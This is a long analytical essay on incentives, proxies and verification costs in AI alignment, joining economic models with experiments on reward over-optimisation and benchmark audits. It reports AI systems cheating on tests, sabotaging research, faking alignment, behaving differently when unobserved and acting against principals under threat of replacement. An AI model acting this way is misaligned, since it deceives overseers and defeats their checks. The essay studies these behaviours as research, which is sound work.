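Liability doesn't give any one firm a reason to build tools that would help all of them. Suppose a library of rare failures costs 10,000 to compile and would save 50 firms 300 each. The firms would save 15,000 in total, but no single firm will spend 10,000 to save 300. A firm that has already collected such records may prefer to keep them from its rivals, who then repeat its mistakes.

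Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for certified datasets, registries of how AI decisions turned out, and independent testers who publish what they find. They also want public money for simulators, like those pilots and doctors already use, where people can practise judgement they no longer learn at work.

The economic case for this spending is strong, but public tests lose their value once developers train on them, so a public body would have to keep some tests secret and regularly replace them. If every firm used the same set of tools, they would also all miss the same problems, so it may be worth paying for several overlapping sets.

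### Wages as a restraint

Even where nobody checks, market prices may give an agent some reason to do useful work. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements studies this in a general equilibrium model, one in which wages and prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. Each firm owns some computing capacity and lets an agent control it. The agent uses part of the capacity for work that the firm combines with human labour to make its product. It diverts the rest to a proxy score that the owner doesn't value, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent maximises

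$$m \times \text{profit} + \psi \log\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_0}\right)$$

where *b* is the capacity it diverts, *ψ* is the weight it puts on the proxy, $b_0$ governs how quickly extra diversion stops paying, and *m* is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep.

If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful computing for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers. The number of engineers is fixed, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, and since the agents value profit, they have more reason to stop diverting.

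Falling wages account for the smaller part of this restraint. With the production function in Pinter's main example, if agents go from diverting nothing to diverting half of all capacity, wages fall by 13% and the profit from one more unit of useful computing rises by 74%. With wages fixed, that profit would still rise by 59%, because each firm has less useful computing left.

### How shared risk weakens the restraint

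Diversion in the model also raises the chance of a shared loss, such as an attack on other firms or a failure that spreads through common systems. The loss destroys part of every firm's income but leaves the agents' proxy scores intact. For example, a program keeps its credit for passing a test even if the firm later loses its revenue. As the loss becomes more likely, *m* falls, so profit counts for less in the agent's decision while the proxy counts as much as before. The agent then diverts more, which makes the loss even more likely. Each agent ignores its own contribution to the risk because it controls only one of many firms.

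Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. In Pinter's numerical example, the same economy has three equilibria. The outputs below are relative to an economy with no diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a shared loss | Output before any loss | Average output after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 | 0.01 |

If agents expect little diversion, they expect their firms to keep most of the profit, so they divert little. If they expect a lot, profit hardly matters to them and they divert nearly everything. The middle equilibrium is unstable. If agents expect slightly more than 35% diversion and keep revising their expectations to match what happens, they end up at 87%. Pinter doesn't model how a real economy would move from one equilibrium to another.

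The weight on the proxy in this case is 0.023. At a weight of 0.018, agents divert nothing if they expect no diversion by others, but divert a good deal if they expect enough of it. At 0.028, the only equilibrium has heavy diversion. A small change in the agents' aims could therefore have a large effect, and an agent with a flawed aim could divert nothing until others started to divert.

These results depend on very severe losses. The shared loss in the numerical case destroys 99% of output. If it destroyed half and everything else stayed the same, there would be only one equilibrium, with about 2% diversion.

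### Shifting money from capacity to checking

Pinter proves that firms in a one-sector economy install too much computing capacity if agents divert some of it and the feedback from shared risk isn't too strong. A small cut by all firms together would then raise welfare, which depends on what people consume now and later. One reason is that no single owner takes the shared risk into account. The other is that when all firms expand, they bid up wages, which weakens the restraint on every agent. In one example, each firm installs 1 unit, but the best amount is 0.86.

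Owners don't always spend too little on verification, though the same reason might suggest they would. In this model, verification lowers the agent's weight on the proxy, and each owner decides how much to buy while treating wages as fixed. When all owners buy more, their agents do more useful work and firms compete for engineers, which raises wages and makes useful work less profitable. In Pinter's example, an owner who raises the intensity of verification by 0.1 expects to recover 0.037 units of capacity for useful work. If all owners do so, each recovers only about 0.034, before any change in risk.

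Without shared risk, owners would therefore buy slightly too much checking. When risk is shared, extra checking also makes the loss less likely, and this benefit can be larger or smaller than the harm from the wage effect. In the same example, the benefit is about four times the harm, so more checking alone raises welfare. This would change only if diversion added much less to the risk.

Moving money from capacity to checking gives a clearer result. Firms in the example start with 1.196 units of capacity, of which agents put 0.753 to useful work and divert 0.443. Suppose firms cut capacity by 0.054 and use roughly the money saved to raise the intensity of verification by 0.1. The cut reduces useful work by about as much as the extra checking increases it. Useful work therefore stays at about 0.75 and wages barely move, while diversion falls to about 0.39, which lowers the chance of a loss.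 Pinter proves that a small shift of this kind raises welfare whenever firms have chosen both amounts in their own interest, agents divert some capacity, and the feedback from risk isn't too strong.

### Why more capacity can help in two sectors

The case for less capacity can reverse when two sectors make goods that people use together, such as software and devices. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work in the software sector then earns more, so agents there divert less.

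In Pinter's example, agents divert 61% of capacity in the software sector and 0.25% in the device sector. For small changes, each extra unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by 0.021 units, while an extra unit of software capacity raises it by 0.634. Welfare rises if the device sector grows or the software sector shrinks, so a small charge on software capacity raises welfare and a charge on device capacity lowers it. An equal charge on both still raises welfare, because the gain in the software sector is larger than the loss in the device sector.

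This is an example, not a general theorem about two-sector economies. Pinter tried 27 combinations of the weights that agents put on the proxy, and expanding the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them, although total diversion rose in 11 of those 25. In the main example, about 94% of the welfare gain comes from better use of computing at the new prices and very little from lower risk, so the reversal is mostly an argument about production. The reversal also depends on the two goods being hard to substitute. If a 1% rise in the relative price of software cut relative demand for it by 3.5% or more, expansion could no longer lower total diversion, and the case for less capacity would return.

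A charge on capacity is also poorly targeted, because a firm pays it whether or not it checks. In the one-firm example, a charge of 15 on every output would leave the firm with 25 if it skipped the check and 5 if it checked, so it would still skip the check.

### Do the assumptions fit AI agents?

Wages restrain an agent only if it values its firm's profit. Pinter suggests that it might, because revenue pays for its computing. But a coding model trained to pass tests may not take engineers' wages into account, and if its weights are fixed, a fall in wages won't change what it does. The restraint could still work through the firm's owners. When useful work becomes more profitable, they have more reason to replace a model that wastes capacity or to pay for better checks. Describing this would take a different economic model, in which the speed of the response depends on how quickly owners notice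 the waste.

Pinter also assumes that the owner knows the agent's aims but can neither change them by contract nor control how the agent uses the capacity. This assumption fits a firm that rents a model from a vendor better than it fits the developer, who can retrain it. Even the firm has some control, since it can restrict the agent's access or switch vendors. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, the gap between private and social choices in Pinter's model would disappear.

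The assumption that each agent is too small to affect wages or risk is doubtful if a few companies supply most of the agents. Pinter therefore considers a controller that runs many firms' agents jointly. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which encourages diversion, and endangers their profits, which discourages it. With the severe losses of the three-equilibrium case, the effect on profits is far stronger. With the milder losses of the verification example, the effect on wages is stronger, and a larger controller would divert more. Many copies of one model may all divert at once without any of them taking their combined effect into account, so they are not equivalent to a joint controller.

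Wages may also restrain agents less as AI takes over more tasks. In a version of the model where the share of tasks that need people falls from 65% to 55%, wages drop by 11% and this restraint weakens. Diversion still falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, because the agents' useful work has become more valuable. This holds only if capacity stays fixed, and more automation would probably lead firms to add capacity.

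### Asking language models for the numbers

Nobody has measured the quantities in this model, so Pinter asked four language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to estimate them. Each gave three assessments of an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. The main questions were how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a shared loss would be if they diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

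With the central answers, the model has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases. Agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a shared loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. This is very weak evidence that real diversion is low, because the low figures come mostly from the estimates put into the model. In the first assessment by Anthropic's Claude, for instance, the estimate without shared risk was 2%, and the model's result was 2.011%. The calculation shows only that shared risk would make little difference if the estimates were right.

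Twelve similar answers from language models are far from twelve independent measurements, because the models learn from overlapping text. The answers also differed on what counts as diversion. Some described tampering with tests inside a firm, while others described actions that affect shared systems. Pinter couldn't verify the exact model versions or settings, and he chose several other parameters himself.

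The less central answers allow much worse outcomes. In two of the 36 scenarios that the language models proposed, the chance of a shared loss is about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found a combination of values within one respondent's stated ranges that produces three equilibria, though no respondent proposed it and nobody knows how likely it is. He suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents divert and how their choices change with firms' reward rules and market prices.

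## Experiments: trained and prompted models under incentives

The economic models make predictions that researchers can test on language models. Optimising a proxy should eventually lower true quality. Changing the rewards should change behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. If a language model resembles an economic agent, its choices should be consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. The evidence on proxies is the most developed, and it includes one result that economic models of effort don't predict.

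### How far optimisation can push a proxy

Over-optimisation is expensive to measure because people have to judge true quality repeatedly as the proxy score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model instead of people. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective and used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true score.

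The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the true score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from what the model originally produced. (It is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence, which for best-of-*n* depends only on *n*.) *α* is how much the proxy helps at first, and *β* is how quickly that help wears off. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, the curve looks like this.

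| Samples, *n* | Distance, *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

Here a developer who takes forty times too many samples loses only about 7% of the best score. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

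If the proxies' errors had been independent and normally distributed, the true score would have kept rising, so the errors must have been of some other kind. Larger proxies and more training data both helped. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

More capable models weren't noticeably worse for the principal. A language model of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimizing the proxy than one of 1.2 billion, but the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards.

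The set-up also had no human raters. The "true" model was the same kind of network as the proxies, and its judgments never varied, whereas human raters tire and disagree. An answer that both networks wrongly rated highly would have counted as good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2025), which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that training a model on human feedback can lead people to approve more incorrect answers, including incorrect programs. In that case the proxy is the rater's approval, and *p* falls because the raters get worse at spotting errors.

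### Curves of other shapes

Some newer methods train a language model directly on raters' choices, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Longer answers often win raters' approval, but correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

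A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily safer to optimise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on reward models that reason before giving a score. These models beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a language model was trained against them. A developer who picks a reward model by its validation accuracy is therefore relying on another proxy. The survey also reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with each round helping less than the last.

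*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. It gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount, which does no damage when used for selection because it still ranks the outputs correctly.

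*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model by reinforcement learning against a proxy reward, and accuracy fell almost from the start. In a run of 476 steps, accuracy on 84 held-out examples was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. By the end, on a larger set of 320 examples, 141 answers that had been right before training were wrong, and only 4 had gone from wrong to right. The answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. This seems to fit the multitask model's prediction that effort shifts towards what is measured, although the theory would also allow accuracy to improve first.

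Even an optimiser that only rewrites a prompt can exploit a proxy. *Optimizing the Score* describes an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which one change to a prompt raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's reasons matched the expected ones. The model had started to copy the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

### Cheating that spread to other tasks

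In these experiments the damage stays within the task, but MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that it can spread beyond it. They taught a pretrained Anthropic model some ways to cheat on programming tests, either through specially written documents or through its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

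The model learned to cheat on tests, as the researchers expected. It also began to behave badly where cheating wasn't possible. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on their own research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misconduct continued in agentic tasks.

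A multitask model predicts that an AI model will neglect whatever the tests miss, but it gives no reason to expect sabotage, which had earned the AI model nothing in training. Rewarding a faulty program may also change what the AI model does in other jobs, so the principal may underestimate the loss *L* if she counts only the damage from that program.

One of the remedies is even harder to explain with a theory of payoffs. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared, even though the reward for cheating had not changed. The fine at the Israeli day-care centres may have worked in a similar way, since it seemed to change what being late meant to parents.

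The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose the tasks, so the experiment shows that such spread is possible, but not how common it is. Its use of real training tasks makes it more relevant to developers than most artificial set-ups.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Theory predicts that audits deter bad answers and that auditors stop when auditing no longer benefits them. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of this prediction on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model. One copy, the solver, either writes a program or declines the task. The other, the auditor, reads the program and either writes one test to show that it is wrong or submits no test. The benchmark's own tests then determine whether the program is correct.

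Some independent evidence supports the theory's assumption that models have an incentive to guess. Song and colleagues (2025), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning can sharply reduce how often a model refuses unanswerable problems. The effect seems milder in logical reasoning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that Gangwani and Bansal (2026) saw only a slight fall in how often a model recognised that the answer was unknown.

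Training lasted 80 rounds. In each round a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, and the solver and then the auditor trained under it. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three runs that used the same number of training steps:

- Fixed-default kept one of the eight sets throughout.
- Fixed-binary gave rewards of only 0 or 1.
- Solver-only had no auditor in training.

The paper calls wrong programs hallucinations and reports them as a share of all samples. On 200 held-out tasks, the rate was 28.6% with the controller and 59.8% with fixed-default, the best of the three alternatives, which gives the reported 52% reduction. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming contests, the rate was 56.75% with the controller and 84% with fixed-binary, a 32% reduction.

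A co-author's post, *alignment as equilibrium design*, instead puts the reduction at roughly 32% against the strongest baseline on held-out validation tasks. The post may describe an earlier set of results. Answering a reader, the co-author described one baseline as using the controller's most popular rewards. But in the paper's records, the controller chose the default set in 9 of the 80 rounds, less often than all but one of the other sets.

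### Where the improvement came from

The solver improved mostly by declining tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt every task, 58% of its programs failed on the held-out tasks, compared with 61.9% before training. On LiveCodeBench, 85% failed, the same as before training.

The model chose well which tasks to decline. When it was forced to write programs for tasks it would have declined, 86% of those programs failed on the held-out tasks and 99% on LiveCodeBench. Together, the figures imply that it declined about a third of the held-out samples. This lost roughly 5 correct programs per hundred samples but avoided 29 wrong ones, which is a good trade for most principals. Yet on LiveCodeBench, the trained pair scored below the untrained model on the principal's scale. That scale gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for declining, so a wrong guess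 can score higher than declining.

The fixed-default run shows the incentives at work. Its rewards for the solver were as follows.

| What happens | Solver's reward |
|---|---|
| Right program | 1 |
| Declined task | 0.1 |
| Wrong program, caught | −1 |
| Wrong program, missed | 0.1 |

If the auditor catches half of all wrong programs, the solver does best to decline any task it has less than a 38% chance of solving. If the auditor never flags anything, guessing is always at least as good as declining. In the experiment, the auditor flagged nothing 99.7% of the time by the middle of training, and the solver kept guessing, as the theory predicts.

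Agarwal and colleagues explain the auditor's silence as the theory would: once right programs became common, the auditor had too little reason to keep looking. But nearly 60% of the held-out samples were still wrong at the end of the run, so there were still many bugs to find. Unlike the auditor in the basic game, this one had to find the bug itself. If it did this poorly, it may have had a simpler reason to stop, because an invalid test lowered its reward by 2 and a false alarm lowered it by 1. Suppose that 60% of programs are wrong, a tenth of the auditor's tests are invalid, and the rest flag half of all programs, right or wrong. The auditor then loses about 0.15 per audit.

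It is also unclear how much the controller gained by adjusting the rewards. Four of its eight reward sets make it worthwhile for the solver to decline hard tasks even if the auditor never flags anything. One of the four gives a reward of 0.55 for declining, so the solver should decline any task it has less than an even chance of solving. The controller used these four sets in 39 of the 80 rounds. A run that kept one of them throughout would show whether the adjustment mattered or only the rewards themselves. A controller that switched sets at random would also be a useful comparison, since the original controller's final estimates for the eight sets were almost equal.

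Other results support the slow adjustment that the theory recommends. With total training held roughly constant, 40 long rounds gave the best outcome, followed by 80 medium rounds and then 160 short ones. The final solver also did fairly well with the untrained auditor, scoring 0.176 on the principal's scale, compared with 0.213 with the final auditor and −0.053 for the original pair. The auditor seems to have been more useful during training than afterwards.

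A further run contradicts the assumption that training finds the agent's best response. A solver trained alone received a reward of 1 for a right program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining, so its best response was to attempt any problem it had more than a 10% chance of solving. Instead, it declined 97.5% of the held-out samples and averaged about 0.11 per sample. The controller's solver would have averaged about 0.42 under these rewards by attempting everything. A plausible explanation is that only declining was rewarded on problems the model never solved, and the habit spread to problems it could have solved. Its hallucination rate was 1%, so it would look excellent if that were the only measure.

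These results come from one training run per method. The error bars cover differences between tasks, so they don't measure how much a second run might differ. A much larger model may also respond differently to these rewards than one with 7 billion parameters. It is also unusually easy to determine who was right in programming compared with other fields.

### Rewards that exaggerate

A principal can sometimes get more of what she wants by rewarding something slightly different. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses a reward *r* for each answer. The follower is a language model that favours rewarded answers but also stays close to its original behaviour, so that

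$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

where *β* sets how strongly it resists change.

In one example, a model initially answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2, respectively. If *β* is 1 and the rewards equal the user's values, the neutral answer appears 23% of the time, because the rewards are too weak to overcome the model's initial tendency. The average value to the user is then 1.23. If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead, the neutral answer appears 69% of the time, and the average value to the user rises to 1.69.

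Wang and colleagues cap the reward, because a model pushed too far from its original behaviour may produce nonsense that scores well. They prove that the best scheme under this cap gives the maximum reward to answers above a threshold and nothing to answers below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with, so it depends on what the model would have produced anyway.

Suppose answers are worth 0, 5 or 10, and the maximum reward quadruples an answer's probability relative to that of an unrewarded answer. If the model originally gives each answer a third of the time, the principal should reward only the best answer, for an average of 7.5. If it originally gives them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, she should also reward the middle answer, which raises the average from 2.4 to 3.1. A sales manager might set a lower target for a beginner for the same reason.

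The theorem describes a follower that obeys the formula exactly, and the proposal requires the user's true values. In practice Wang and colleagues use a learned reward model, so exaggerating the reward can also exaggerate the model's mistakes. They tested a relaxed version of the scheme by steering models as they wrote, without changing their weights. On average it won or tied more than 66% of comparisons with other methods, as judged by GPT-4, which is itself a proxy for the user. The experiment supports the scheme as a way to steer outputs, but it can't show how a model would respond to such rewards over a long training run.

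### Prompted agents with two principals

Researchers can also describe an incentive in a prompt and see what the model chooses. This takes far less compute than training a model under that incentive. The choices show how an already trained model reacts to a described situation, but they are only weak evidence of what training under the incentive would produce.

In an early experiment, described in *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a shopping task with two principals. A customer wanted an electric car if possible. They told the model to act in the customer's interests, but also that it represented Shell Oil and was deeply committed to Shell's profits. The model could buy a Tesla or a petrol Porsche, and had to explain its choice. They varied who would see the explanation.

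GPT-3.5 bought the Porsche in 62% to 77% of the recorded choices, depending on the settings, when Shell would see the explanation, but in at most 9% when Shell wouldn't. This resembles moral hazard, with Shell as the principal and GPT-3.5 as an agent that behaves differently when the principal won't see its explanation. GPT-4 bought the Porsche almost every time, regardless of who would see the explanation.

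The Tesla was always the first option, so a habit of picking the first item could have affected the result. In one of the settings where Shell couldn't see the explanation, only 18 of GPT-3.5's 30 attempts produced a usable choice. The model also had nothing to gain or lose from Shell's opinion, except that it was instructed to play someone who cared. Phelps and Ranson used the prompt as a stand-in for values acquired in training, but a model following an instruction to be loyal may differ from one trained to be loyal.

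### Do models choose consistently?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that no prompt had assigned. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tried to fit a utility function to the answers. The fit was better for larger models. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which random choices among three outcomes would produce a quarter of the time. The values their choices implied for gambles were also closer to the average value of the prizes.

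The as-if defence of economic models depends on something like this, but also on preferences staying the same when the question changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested language models on questions about cultural values and found that the answers could change with the format of the question. A model forced to choose between two outcomes will answer even when it has no preference, and a simple rule such as "pick the outcome that saves more people" gives perfectly consistent answers.

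The model also loses nothing by answering a questionnaire consistently. An employer cares whether a worker who says he values honesty will be honest when it costs him a bonus. For a language model, the comparable test is whether a utility function fitted to its stated choices predicts what it does as an agent, with tools and a task to finish. If it didn't, economists could use the function to describe the model's answers, but not to design incentives.

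### Payments and threats in a prompt

*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether promising a model a tip or threatening it improves its accuracy, as it might if the model values money or fears punishment. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, neither tips nor threats generally had a significant effect, although different wordings could help or hurt on individual questions.

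An economist would expect an offer of money to have an effect only if the model had been performing below its ability, believed the offer and valued the payment. The lack of an effect doesn't show which condition failed, but it is evidence against treating a sentence about money as equivalent to a wage.

Stated penalties can affect a model's choice when they are attached to one of the options. In *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked models to play a game for points and told them that the highest-scoring option would cause them pain. Several models switched to a lower-scoring option once the stated pain was severe enough. This has the form of an economic trade-off, but it doesn't show that the models felt or feared anything, because they could have behaved the same way by completing the story as a person would.

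Threats to a model's continued operation have had more worrying effects. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites simulations by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from several developers acted against their principals. According to the paper, this could be avoided only if the model faced no threat of replacement and its goals did not conflict with the principal's. Taken at face value, this suggests that dismissal, the standard penalty in economic models, could provoke the behaviour it is supposed to deter. However, the scenarios were invented, and a model may have treated them as fiction.

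### Experiments that change the check

To test whether alignment fails when verification costs too much, researchers would have to vary the cost of checking and hold everything else constant. Few of these experiments come close to doing so. The closest may be the work of Gao and colleagues on the amount of training data, because a developer has to pay for each human comparison. More comparisons produced a better proxy, which a developer could then optimise with less loss. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines the same relation and how far a developer should let a model move from its original behaviour, given the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. Both concern the cost of building a proxy, which is separate from the cost of checking a particular output.

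Other experiments vary the quality of the check. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models with 4 billion parameters explain decisions made under rules that a program can execute, so the program can check both the decision and the stated reasons exactly. The researchers built seven faulty versions of this verifier, each with an error at one stage, and measured how far each was from the truth before training, so that they could compare a known flaw with what a model learns from it. They also found that rewards based only on the right decision stopped being informative within a few steps, which is a reason to use a more detailed check.

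*Honesty Is a Race* studies models that earn a reward for claiming that a statement is derivable, or that a program is correct, whether or not the claim is true. The honest alternative succeeds only some of the time, at a measured rate. If the unchecked claim earns 0.5 and an honest answer earns 1 but succeeds 30% of the time, a reward-maximising agent would bluff. Varying the success rate would show whether trained models switch between bluffing and honesty at the point that economics predicts or at a different one, like the solver that declined almost everything.

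Agarwal and colleagues also cite research on how to spend a limited audit budget. *Control Tax* (Terekhov and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the safety cost of monitoring under such a budget. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) study one person overseeing many agents. They find that random audits can do better than auditing the outputs in which the agents are least confident when the agents' confidence is unreliable and their errors in judging it are correlated, much as shared blind spots weaken an AI checker.

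A more direct test would need only a small change to the solver-auditor experiment. Researchers could subtract a fixed amount from the auditor's reward for every test it writes, and repeat the training with deductions of different sizes. In the basic game, a smaller deduction raises the share of good answers, but a harsher penalty for the solver doesn't. Comparing the effects of both changes in trained models, with several runs of each version, would show whether reducing the deduction improves behaviour as the theory predicts.

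## Observation: proxies and checking costs in systems in use

Systems in ordinary use have real stakes and real reviewers, but several things tend to change at once. The most detailed records come from software, because a change usually goes through tests, review and release, each of which produces data.

### Keeping a benchmark accurate

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, is a proxy for skill at software engineering. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of twelve open-source projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and passes if the fix makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that already passed. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in total, and kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

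Many faulty problems still remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, in which at least 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix failed unless it happened to use that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify.

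The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among 138 that OpenAI picked because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. A sample chosen this way was bound to contain many faulty problems, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the full 500. If the other problems were sound and nobody could solve the faulty ones, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%.

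The audit also provides little evidence about *p*, the probability that a high-scoring output is good, because it sampled problems that models often fail. Such problems are useful for finding tests that reject correct programs. But *p* falls when tests accept bad programs, and those tests are more likely to belong to problems that models usually pass.

OpenAI's second finding has more to do with *p*. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems, so the models had probably seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and the software version that introduced it. A model can therefore pass partly from memory, and its score then overstates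 how well it would repair a new bug.

In economic models of gaming, the agent's effort causes this sort of decay, but here public answers were enough. A model of the decision to pay for upkeep fits better, because the score stays informative only if somebody keeps replacing the problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

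The sample was again selective. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks didn't get the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

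A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be correct programs that happened to satisfy an overly strict test. Others may be incomplete programs, because for 9.4% of the tasks, the fault engineers named most often was poor test coverage. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

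The audits give a rough idea of verification cost, *c*. They took at least 830 individual reviews for the first benchmark and 1,430 for the second, on top of the original 5,100. OpenAI gives no prices or hours, but says models now make it practical to find flaws that were once too costly to look for. This counts against the view that checking has to stay expensive. But the engineers found about a quarter more broken tasks than the agents did, and OpenAI wants experienced developers to write the next benchmarks.

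The audits also weaken one piece of evidence for the measurability gap, the claim that AI output is growing faster than people's ability to check it. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that Catalini and colleagues support this claim partly with a rise in SWE-bench accuracy from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. Some of that rise may reflect memorization.

### Three time horizons for one model

The research nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended on how METR scored cheating.

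| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

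These figures show how the agent responds to a proxy and how much a check can matter. Taking every pass at face value would give an estimated time horizon at least 24 times as long as the standard method gives.

It's less clear that an economic model would have predicted the cheating. In Becker's account, an offender weighs his gain against the expected penalty, but METR's scoring gave the AI model nothing to gain or lose. The tendency more likely came from earlier training, though the prompt may have contributed, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. The multitask model would predict this behaviour in an AI model trained to pass tests that it could exploit. To confirm that explanation, researchers would need to know which rewards OpenAI used and what the AI model did under them.

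METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was so visible, because this meant OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. The same ambiguity exists in the game between a solver and an auditor, where catching fewer bad answers can mean that the answers are better or that the auditor is worse. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

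### More code and thinner review

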